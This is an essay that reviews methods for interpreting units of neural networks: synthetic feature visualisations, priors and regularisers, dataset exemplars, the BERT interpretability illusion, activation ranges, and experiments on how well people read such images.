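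Real searches seem closer to this case than to the ideal one. Olah and colleagues report that the images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search has not converged. When they switched off every other regulariser, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the fine patterns. They say it is hard to tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. If the objective has several peaks, a different path can also lead to a different peak. The reply therefore holds only for an objective with one peak and a search that runs until it converges. It doesn't cover jitter or rotation, which change the objective and which Olah and colleagues used for most of their published images.

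### Letting a second network draw

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, left the drawing to a generator network. It turns a code *h* of 4,096 numbers into an image *G*(*h*). Its makers had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, while another network tried to tell the reconstructions from real photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet, the large labelled collection used to train CaffeNet. To visualise a unit, the search leaves both networks fixed and changes only the code:

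$$h^* = \arg\max_h\,[\,a(G(h)) - \lambda\lVert h\rVert\,]$$

The results look much more like photographs than earlier visualisations did, but this makes it harder to say where their contents come from. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes activation maximisation in terms of probability, which makes the difficulty clearer. A search with a learned prior looks for an image that scores highly on

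$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ measures how strongly image *x* favours the chosen unit over others in its layer, and $p(x)$ is how likely the prior makes the image. Suppose that bare fur gives the unit a value of 0.9 and fur with a snout gives it only 0.6, but the prior makes the second image twice as likely. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, and 0.6 × 2 is more than 0.9 × 1. The search will prefer the snout although the unit prefers bare fur.

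In the generator study, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their prior had this kind of influence. They trained three versions of CaffeNet, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and reassembled them at random for the first network, swapped their colour channels for the second, and blurred them for the third. With the same generator as before, the images for units trained on ordinary photographs often showed whole, natural-looking objects, while those for units trained on altered photographs showed objects in pieces, in the wrong colours or without fine detail.

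This is good evidence, because the researchers knew what a faithful image would look like and the generator had not been trained on altered photographs. They also split five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", into typical views and the rest. Units trained on the typical views produced images of typical views, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows. This suggests that earlier images without whole animals or buses reflected the training data.

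Other results from the same study suggest that the prior does matter. For the same units, the generator produced images of repeated fragments when it worked from codes for one of CaffeNet's convolutional layers, and images of coherent objects when it worked from a later layer's codes. The researchers suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search cannot determine whether the image shows one robin or four. The generator also produced poor human and animal faces, so an unconvincing face could be caused by the generator rather than the unit. Image quality seemed to fall as the network under study became less like CaffeNet.

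So the unit, rather than the prior, seems to account for the broken-up objects and unusual colours in these images, but the tests do not show this for every detail. If most of a generator's training photographs that contain fur also contain a snout, the generator may add a snout whenever it produces fur to activate a unit. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a synthetic image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That argument is stronger when the prior contains no information about lawns.

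### Starting from photographs and asking for variety

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, wanted a separate image for each kind of input that excites a unit. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", they sorted all the training photographs of the class (about 1,300) into ten groups by the network's activations and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group. They then ran activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise. The images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant. Those for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier and the front of a shop.

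An average of 15 photographs of red peppers is already a reddish blob of about the right shape, so the recognisable form comes partly from the photographs. The "grocery store" images show how much the starting image can matter. CaffeNet classified one of them as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" in second place, because the search had not moved far enough from its starting point for the "grocery store" unit to have the highest activation. Such an image may still show part of what excites the unit, since training photographs of grocery stores do show rows of fruit. A useful control would be to start from the pepper average and maximise an unrelated unit, since any pepper left in the result would come from the photographs.

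Olah and colleagues produce variety from noise, without choosing photographs first. For each image in a batch they compute a table $G$ recording how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together, a rough description of its textures, and then add a diversity term that rewards differences between these tables:

$$C = -\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

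Here vec(*G*) is the table written as one long list. The term rises towards zero as the tables become less alike. The method showed that unit 143 did not need eyes, but Olah and colleagues warn that pressure to make images different can also introduce unrelated features, such as eyes. An eye that appears under this pressure is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. If the unit activates strongly for an image without eyes, that is still good evidence that it doesn't need them.

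### Fixing the spectrum

Fel and colleagues found that Olah's method fails on many newer networks. They visualised all 1,000 ImageNet classes for one such network, a vision transformer, and compared the average strength of each wave with that in ImageNet photographs. The synthetic images had far more fine detail than the photographs.

The feature visualisation method MACO treats an image as a sum of waves and changes only their phases (where their light and dark parts fall) during the search. It fixes each wave's magnitude (how strong it is) at the average over a set of natural images. It does this because experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs two random transformations (adding noise and cropping), while Olah's method needs about a dozen on some networks.

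Because the magnitudes are the same for every unit, they cannot explain why an image for one class shows a shark and another shows a bird. This is an advantage over priors that have learned what objects look like. But the constraint is still strong. MACO can't produce an image filled with uniform fine stripes, even for a unit that would respond to nothing else, because such an image has nearly all its strength at a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature.

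They also measured how much making the images readable lowers the class score. On a transformer called FlexiViT, MACO images gave an average class score of 5.12. Removing cropping raised the score to about 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs of their classes. So some of the most plausible images excite a unit much less than other images can.

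### What has changed since 2025

Researchers still use hand-designed priors. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise, penalises large pixel values and total variation, and applies random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, much as researchers did a decade ago. What is new is the unit it visualises, a direction found by a sparse autoencoder. A better choice of direction may reduce the number of features mixed together in the image, but the priors still shape the image in the same way.

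Other methods use large image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, produce an image that excites the chosen neurons. The image is realistic because Stable Diffusion makes realistic images. It is also limited to what a prompt can describe, so the method is poorly suited to patterns that nobody has a word for. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly argues that going from an image to a prompt loses information, and that for units inside a network this loss can make the method useless. It proposes another diffusion-based method, EnergyDPS, to avoid the problem.

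*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. The search starts from an image that the model generated while researchers steered it with the feature under study. This image reflects the feature more directly than an average of chosen photographs does, but it also reflects whatever else the model tends to draw. A recognisable object in the result could therefore come from the feature or from those other tendencies.

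An earlier method, *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023), deliberately adds recognisable content to the image. Its search increases a neuron's activation and the score of a chosen class together, and also rewards similarity to a text prompt for that class. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and sentences, measures the similarity. The resulting image shows what might activate the neuron in a picture of a chosen class, such as fireboats. This can help explain a network's mistake about fireboats, but a fireboat in the image is no evidence that the neuron detects them.

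### Does a readable image have to be less faithful?

Offert argues that people interpret a network before they see a picture of it, because making its states visible requires reducing a space of many dimensions to two or three and then regularising the result until it looks natural. The point about dimensions applies to maps of a whole layer and to the grouping of photographs in multifaceted visualisation. It applies less well to an ordinary synthetic image, which has as many pixel values as the network's input. The point about regularisation is right about almost every published visualisation.

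Offert illustrates the problem with Gabriel Goh's use of a generator network to visualise Yahoo's pornography classifier. The "least pornographic" images showed hills and streams, from which Goh inferred that the training data had included pastoral scenes as negative examples. Offert concludes that a category defined only by what it excludes had gained positive and quite arbitrary content. He recommends showing many images of a unit instead of one, which is sensible, but images from the same generator would all share its biases.

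Offert and Bell make the stronger claim that a visualisation's legibility is inversely proportional to how well it represents a network's way of seeing. The FlexiViT measurements give this some support, if how well an image represents a unit is measured by how strongly it activates that unit. Other results count against a strict inverse relation. MACO images were closer to natural photographs than images made by Olah's method, and they also gave higher class scores (5.12 against 3.22). In their generator study, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was, although their generator had already excluded most of the unreadable images.

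The claim also depends on what the image is meant to show. If it is meant to show which of all possible images excites a unit most, a prior makes the answer worse because it excludes candidates. But a classifier normally receives photographs, so one can defend a natural-image prior as a way of choosing the kind of input the unit receives in practice. Static that excites the "lion" unit is a correct answer to the first question, which matters to someone worried about an attacker who could feed the network static, but it is not what someone trying to understand the unit's ordinary work wants to know.

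This defence works only if the prior matches those inputs. A prior based on ImageNet would be a poor guide to a network that reads X-rays. Even for photographs, removing fine patterns may remove something the unit uses. Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that nobody has conclusively shown that such patterns are absent from natural images, and real fur and fabric contain fine detail. A prior can also mislead even when it gets the frequency of each feature right, because snouts often do accompany fur. Olah and colleagues warn that strong regularisation risks such misleading correlations. A weaker prior may be better for deciding whether a unit detects fur or snouts, even if the resulting image is uglier.

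### Tuning until the picture makes sense

The essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that researchers tune their visualisation methods until they can understand the images. It compares these researchers to a psychologist who tries one statistical analysis after another until a result counts as significant. The data correspond to the network, the analysis to the visualisation method, and the significance threshold to the researcher's feeling that an image makes sense. On this view, the images can suggest hypotheses but not test them, because the researchers did not fix the method in advance.

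Researchers have tuned their methods in this way. In the generator study, Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings for the penalty, the number of steps and the step size, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. The same group's multifaceted method averages 15 photographs because 15 worked better than 1, 50, 100 or 200. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that people cherry-pick when they generate these images.

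The seriousness of the criticism that visualisation methods are tuned for readability depends on the hypothesis. The criticism is decisive against using readable images as proof that networks learn readable features, because a method that gave unreadable images would probably not have been kept. It is less damaging to the hypothesis that unit 143 detects fur and not the tops of dogs' heads. Tuning for readability would bias that comparison only if it favoured one of the two, which it might, since a head is easier to recognise than a patch of texture. The networks trained on altered photographs also passed a test that tuning for attractive pictures could easily have made them fail.

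A synthetic image can also suggest a test that doesn't depend on how the image looks. Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes a network that captions photographs. When researchers synthesised images to make it output "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches and trees but no birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird. The synthetic images were exploratory in the essay's sense, but the edited photograph confirmed that the network could produce a caption about a bird when none was present.

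### People behind fences and landscapes in lenses

Offert and Bell stop between those two stages in their own case studies. They visualised output units of InceptionV3, using jitter and a total variation filter, and selected by hand the images that seemed to reveal something unexpected about ImageNet. An image for "fence" appeared to contain both the fence's geometric structure and people behind it. They looked through the roughly 1,300 photographs in that class and found a few with people confined behind fences.

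The photographs support the reading of the image, since people appeared in the data and the prior had no information about people. They don't show how much a person contributes to the "fence" score. Offert and Bell infer that a picture of somebody behind a fence will look more fence-like to the classifier. This is plausible and easy to test by removing the person from a photograph and comparing the scores. Instead, they ran a Google reverse image search on a photograph from the class in which the person was much more prominent than the fence, and it returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing. They consider a connection between ImageNet and Google's search likely but unverifiable. Either way, the result concerns Google's system, not the unit in InceptionV3.

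They had taken the landscapes reflected in the "sunglass" image for deserts, but later called this impression a chimera and attributed it to outside information added by both the software and the viewer. The software could have contributed through a filter that smooths out small differences between pixels. Such a filter would remove leaves and windows sooner than it removed a horizon, leaving something quite like a desert whatever the original scenery had been.

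The fence and the sunglasses are both evidence against the claim that the more readable an image is, the less faithful it is. Offert and Bell found the reflections because the image was regularised enough for them to see a landscape in it, and the data did contain reflections. Their mistake was to interpret the image too specifically. Photographing the same pair of sunglasses reflecting a desert, a forest and a blank wall, then comparing the unit's scores, could show whether it responds to reflected scenery at all and whether it responds more to deserts than to other scenery.

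## What the strongest responses reveal about a unit's other responses

A synthetic image shows only what excites the unit most, even if a prior has added nothing misleading to it and everyone agrees about what it depicts. In the invented example below, two units have their strongest responses to the same three photographs but respond quite differently to the rest.

| Photograph | Ball unit | Stripe unit |
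|---|---|---|
| Baseball on grass | 10 | 10 |
| Baseball in a glove | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Close-up of a baseball | 9 | 9 |
| Golf ball | 5 | 0.5 |
| Plain white ball | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Orange | 4 | 0.2 |
| Zebra | 0.4 | 5 |
| Deckchair | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Candy cane | 0.2 | 4 |

A researcher who displayed the top three would show the same pictures for both units, and would probably call both baseball detectors. The name fits their highest activations, but later layers receive the lower ones too. Suppose a larger dataset contains 10 baseballs, which excite the stripe unit to 9.5 on average, and 200 other striped things, which excite it to 4.5. The baseballs add 95 to the unit's total activation, and the other striped things add 900. So about 90% of the activation the unit passes on comes from striped things that the top three don't show.

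### What follows from a maximum

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues require that someone who understands a unit be able to predict its activation for new inputs. They treat the unit as a function *f* that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation in the same range. Their imaginary user gets the input with the highest activation, the input with the lowest, and both activations, which is more than feature visualisation normally supplies. The user then applies a decoder, which is any rule for turning these four items into a prediction for every possible input. It could be a formula, a program or a person looking at the pictures.

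One decoder always achieves something. It predicts the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations, and it can never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that for neural networks, and for several simpler kinds of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every unit *f* and every decoder *D*, there is another function *f′* of the same kind, with the same extremes, for which

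$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f'))\rVert_\infty \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Here Φ(*f′*) stands for the four items the user receives, and the left side is the decoder's largest error on any input.

Two units that each take a single pixel as input show why. Both give 0 for black and 1 for white. The first stays at 0 until mid-grey and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. (Tilting the flat parts very slightly makes black and white the only extremes and hardly changes the numbers.) For mid-grey, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. A decoder has the same information about both, so it must make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong about one of them by at least 0.5. It can't even determine whether the activation for mid-grey is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

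Both functions consist of straight pieces, and a large enough network can compute any function of that sort. Telling the user that the unit belongs to a neural network therefore rules out neither function. Adding that training minimised the network's error doesn't help, because each function would be the best fit for some set of training data.

Some kinds of knowledge about the function improve prediction. If the user knows that the activation never changes faster than the brightness, only a straight line from 0 to 1 is possible, and prediction is perfect. If the activation may change twice as fast as the brightness, both the early and late climbers are possible again. Knowing that the function is convex, meaning that its graph never bulges upwards, rules out the early climber but leaves the late climber and the straight line. These differ by 0.5 at mid-grey, so the guaranteed error falls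 only to a quarter of the range.

Weighted sums are a more surprising case because they are about the simplest thing a unit can compute. Let *p* and *q* be the brightnesses of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The units 0.9*p* − 0.1*q* + 0.1 and 0.1*p* − 0.9*q* + 0.9 both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the extremes always determine the function only if it is constant or a straight line with one input. They add that a regulariser might make weighted sums recoverable, as the penalty on squared pixel values does for a first-layer filter. A prior can therefore provide information about a unit that the maximum alone does not.

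The argument also applies to dataset exemplars. Two functions made of straight pieces can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly, even near those points.

### How much the theorem rules out

These worst-case results show that a rival function exists, but not that training would ever produce it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their rival functions are very simple and so can't be dismissed as exotic, but they leave open how often such functions occur in trained networks.

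People who have studied a unit's synthetic images can pick which of two photographs activates it more strongly more often than chance, which seems to contradict the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues answer that a viewer's way of guessing may happen to suit that particular unit. The same way of guessing would fail for some other possible unit with the same synthetic images, and the viewer can't tell in advance which of the two units she is looking at.

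That answer is correct, but it applies to almost any evidence about a unit. Even if we knew the activations for a million photographs, an unrestricted function could still take any value on other inputs, and the theorem measures the largest error on any single input. So the answer shows that we need background knowledge to interpret the strongest images, for instance about how smoothly activations change between similar photographs, and that we can't get this knowledge from the images themselves. It doesn't show that the strongest images are a worse sample than others.

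If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should find simpler units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units whose interpretability had been scored in an earlier experiment with human participants. They ran activation maximisation starting from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most strongly, and measured how sharply the search changed direction between steps. Units whose searches turned less at the start tended to have better scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score). But this relation held only for the first few of 512 steps, and the straightness of the whole path showed no relation to the scores. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

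### Missing information and ambiguous images

The theorem doesn't depend on the images being ambiguous. A decoder receives the exact pixels, so it can't mistake a snout for a patch of fur, and it still fails. The three baseball photographs are equally clear. Everyone who knows baseball agrees about what they depict, and a caption could specify what a researcher is using them to say, but they don't show how the unit responds to golf balls or zebras.

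Conversely, an image can contain everything there is to know about how a unit responds but have no determinate pictorial content for some viewers. Suppose a unit is a linear filter and its image is a copy of its weights. Someone who knows the scale of the copy can calculate the unit's response to every input, yet people may see only a grey smudge in the image, or disagree about whether it shows an edge or a shadow.

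The two faults need different remedies. Captions, arrows and contrasting pairs can help people read an image in one way, but they can't show how the stripe unit responds to zebras if nobody has measured it. More photographs from other parts of the unit's range would fill that gap, but viewers might still be just as unsure how to describe what they see. Neither fault implies that a unit lacks determinate content, since the ball unit and the stripe unit both respond in definite ways.

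### Different paths through the network

Anyone who uses a synthetic image to learn how a unit responds to photographs assumes that both excite the unit for similar reasons. Networks can be built so that their visualisations misrepresent them, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked this assumption in an ordinary network. They used output units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) because each has a known class. They reasoned that if a synthetic image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

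To compare two images, they listed all the activations in a layer for each, ranked both lists and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The result, Spearman's correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They applied it to pairs of photographs from one class, pairs from different classes, and pairs consisting of a photograph and a synthetic image for its class. They then rescaled the results so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. For example, if those two kinds of pair correlated at 0.40 and 0.30, and photographs correlated with synthetic images at 0.32, the rescaled score would be 0.2. (These figures are invented.)

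Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes across the network's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers chose ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared only a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified. Through the first two thirds of the network, the rescaled score was close to 0, meaning that the synthetic images were roughly as unlike photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity led to the same conclusion.

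A test with photographs from NINCO, a collection that shares no classes with ImageNet, counts against unfamiliarity as a general explanation for why synthetic images follow a different path through the network. Except in the last few layers, pairs of photographs from the same NINCO class were processed much more similarly than synthetic images and ImageNet photographs of their class. The researchers concede, however, that synthetic images may be far stranger than anything in NINCO.

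Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their measurement does not fully support this, though it gives good reason not to assume that a unit's high activations for a synthetic image and for a photograph have the same cause. The measurement covers every unit in a layer, including units that have little effect on the "cat" score. A picture of several cats' faces without a background might strongly excite the units that matter to that score, yet its activations could correlate poorly with those for photographs because the units for sofas and grass would be inactive. Comparing only the units that most influence the score would be more informative. The study also covers only output units, and units in middle layers could give different results.

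An image could also pass this check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic synthetic image of cows on grass would follow the same path through the network as the photographs, so the check would not reveal that the cows were irrelevant to the unit. Strongly activating photographs pass automatically, because the check tests whether an image is processed as photographs are.

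### One neuron and several collections of sentences

Dataset exemplars avoid the problem of unnatural inputs, but they depend on which dataset the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a striking example in BERT, a language model made by Google. BERT's final layer turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. (They took the numbers at a marker that BERT places at the start of the text.)

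They first tested neuron 221 on 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of particular songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. Then they searched 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from another researcher's question-answering dataset. The top sentences there began with dates and reported events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top examples described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would have a clear and confident idea of what the neuron detects.

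To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers added 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia and picked neurons at random. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they noticed, such as a shared topic, word or grammatical form. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, some contained those that scored highest along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and some were chosen at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were chosen at random.

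| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators were not merely imagining the patterns, because they seldom both saw the same one in a random set. When they did, it covered about five of the ten sentences, compared with nearly seven for neurons. But the patterns changed with the collection, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

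### Clusters and directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. They distinguish three ways in which the space might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction. Starting from any sentence and moving that way, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the part of the space that one collection occupies.
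- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but moving one way does not consistently lead to more of them.

A local concept can produce a convincing list of exemplars. Suppose questions about songs form a cluster that happens to lie further along neuron 221's axis than anything else on Quora. The ten questions with the highest activations will all be about songs, even if making a sentence more song-like does not generally raise the activation. A different cluster will lie furthest along the axis in a dataset from another part of the space.

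There is strong evidence for the first part of this explanation, that the collections occupy largely different regions. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. To test whether clusters account for the patterns, the researchers measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another and how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The two distributions overlapped by an average of 0.026 for directions with a recognisable pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small. The researchers note that this measure can't distinguish local concepts from global ones on its own, so they rely on the changes between collections to exclude global concepts.

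They did find some directions that track the same word across collections. They divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady change in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four. The words were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "if", which a reader would hardly notice in a list of ten sentences about songs.

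Unusual sentences add to the problem. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them specifically responds to. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even the most distant 10%. They also partly blame the annotators, who reported anywhere from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

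Combining the collections would not necessarily have helped. When the researchers compared the top tens from two collections for the same neuron, the ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a combined top ten would have repeated one collection's list and hidden the other's. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a deliberately varied collection of text, so that their findings would hold across contexts. This was sensible, but they then kept the 20 strongest prompts for each neuron, and one kind of text could still fill all 20 places. Listing the strongest examples from each source separately would reveal more.

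Neuron 221 may still have a determinate content, since it may respond to something the songs, dates and briefcases share that nobody has named. "Song titles" correctly described the ten sentences but was wrong as a general description of the neuron.

### Random directions and random networks

If the top examples for a random direction look as coherent as those for a neuron, their coherence can't be evidence that the neuron is a special unit of the network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already reported coherent examples for random directions in image networks. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a rounded stroke at the top. Random directions in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, also gave rows of similar-looking pictures. The researchers concluded that meaning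 belongs to the whole space of activations rather than to individual neurons.

Another conclusion is possible. If a layer places similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction will be neighbours and will look alike. Coherent exemplars would then be evidence of how the layer groups images, but little evidence about the direction itself. The BERT study is also better evidence than the image study, in which the researchers inspected the rows without blind annotators or random sets for comparison. Random directions do not always do as well as neurons, as Olah and colleagues' synthetic images showed, so the control needs to be repeated for each network and layer.

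In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a newer version of the control to sparse autoencoders. They fitted these dictionaries of directions to Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and to copies of the same models with random weights. A large language model described 100 directions from each dictionary, using examples of text that activated them, and the researchers scored how well each description predicted which words would activate the direction.

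For the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that replaced each input word with fresh random numbers, so the method does not give high scores to everything. In the smallest model, random weights produced lower scores. Earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random networks, both in networks with a single layer and in networks that process chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be easier than chess in this respect because many concepts in language appear rarely and have their own words.

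Many directions in the random networks responded to just one word or a few words. A random network can preserve the difference between one word and another, so a description such as "responds to the word 'river'" may be entirely accurate. In the trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, but this did not happen in the random networks. The control therefore tests whether a direction reflects something the network learned, not whether its description is accurate.

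### Sampling the whole range

A more direct remedy for the problem in the opening table is to look at moderate and weak activations as well. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extend a method that normally uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. The method needs photographs in which people have labelled regions as "sky", "street" or "black", for example. For each unit, it searches for the combination of up to three labels, such as "street AND NOT car", that best matches the places where the unit is active. It scores each combination by dividing the area where the labels and the active places overlap by the area that either covers.

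La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and ran the search separately for each. In the last layer of the image classifier ResNet18, some units became more specialised as activation increased. Unit 455, for example, matched streets in increasingly specific settings. Unit 368 matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so its strongest activations would have been a poor guide to its other responses.

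In the lowest range, 93% of 128 randomly chosen units matched only vague combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey". The researchers suspected that the search returned these by default, and confirmed it by running the method on untrained networks, where every range produced labels of this kind. The lowest range also had the best average matching score, 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the highest range, because colours cover so much of a photograph that they overlap with almost any pattern of activity. Without the untrained networks for comparison, a researcher might have taken the higher score as evidence that these vague labels were the best descriptions.

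An earlier study had found that 31% of units responded to unrelated concepts in their highest range of activation. When La Rosa and colleagues considered the whole range, the figure rose to about 85%. They warn that judging whether concepts are related is subjective. The larger figure may also exaggerate the variety because the method records activation separately at each position in a photograph, and the lower activations often came from the surroundings of an object that produced higher ones. If a unit responds strongly to a tower and weakly to the sky around it, the weak response might be the strong one spreading into neighbouring positions rather than a response to sky. Testing the unit on photographs of sky without a tower would settle this.

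*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) offers a different interpretation of moderate activations. It reports that a single neuron's activations in a language model form a roughly bell-shaped distribution for each concept, with a different average for each. Its method, NeuronLens, assigns each concept a band of activations around that average. Suppose one concept averages 3 and another 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Bands that extend two standard deviations either way run from 1 to 5 and from 4 to 8, so an activation of 4.5 could belong to either concept. Narrower bands overlap less but miss more examples of each concept.

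*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a simpler view, in which the direction of activity determines its meaning and its size shows roughly how intense or certain the feature is. A zebra that excites the stripe unit to 5 would then be a weaker case of the same feature as a baseball that excites it to 10. If the bands of NeuronLens are right for this unit, 5 might instead indicate zebras as a separate concept. Gradually fading the zebra's stripes would help to decide between these views. The activation should fall steadily on the simpler view, but if the unit has a zebra band, it should stay near 5 for as long as the animal is clearly a zebra.

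Methods published in 2026 still tend to start with strong responses. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) records a neuron's responses across a whole probing dataset, but forms its hypothesis from examples with consistently high activations and then tests it. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) compares sounds that reach at least 60% of a neuron's maximum with sounds that reach at most 20%, and treats these limits as rules of thumb. For the two units in the opening table, the limits would be 6 and 2. The strong group would contain the same three baseballs for both units, but the weak group would contain zebras for the ball unit and golf balls for the stripe unit. The weak examples would therefore distinguish the units, although neither group would include the stripe unit's response of 5 to zebras.

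Random sampling includes the responses that the strongest examples leave out, and it also supports statistical conclusions. If a researcher fixes a description in advance and it correctly predicts the unit's response to 300 randomly drawn photographs, she can be 95% confident that it fails for no more than about 1% of photographs from the same source. The 300 photographs with the strongest responses would not support this conclusion, because they are not a random sample. But random sampling can easily miss rare responses. If a unit's strongest responses occur in 0.5% of photographs, a random sample of 300 will contain only one or two of them on average. Researchers can avoid both problems by drawing some photographs at random from each part of the unit's activation range and reporting how common each part is. Their conclusions still apply only to the source they sampled, so someone who had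 sampled every level of neuron 221's activation on Quora would not have known about the briefcases.

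## Experiments on what people and models read from the images

Even images that cover every level of a unit's activation are useless to a viewer who can't tell what they have in common. Researchers published feature visualisations for about ten years before anyone measured whether the images help people predict what a hidden unit will do.

### Choosing the stronger photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues report two experiments in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one from among those that excite a particular channel of GoogLeNet most and one from among those that excite it least. Beside them were reference images, usually nine with very high activations for the channel and nine with very low ones. The participant chose the photograph she thought belonged with the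 high-activation references and rated her confidence on a three-point scale. The references were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from ImageNet, and a control condition had no references.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could to find an upper limit on how much the images can help. In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels. They chose correctly on 82±4% of trials with synthetic references and 92±2% with photographs (ranges are two standard errors either way). Guessing would give 50%, and without references they did little better than that. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and much more often very confident.

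The second experiment covered 80 channels and included 13 lay people as well as ten experts. With a single reference image, participants scored 65±5% when it was synthetic and 73±4% when it was a photograph. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). But the experts were people familiar with convolutional networks, and that knowledge doesn't help someone recognise, for example, a snout. The two groups were presumably about equally good at recognising such things, so we can't tell from this result whether that ability matters.

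The photographs had an obvious advantage as explanations because participants were also choosing between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is usually to understand how it responds to natural inputs. The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they may show strongly something that photographs contain only weakly. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early, at the activation that photographs reach, the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

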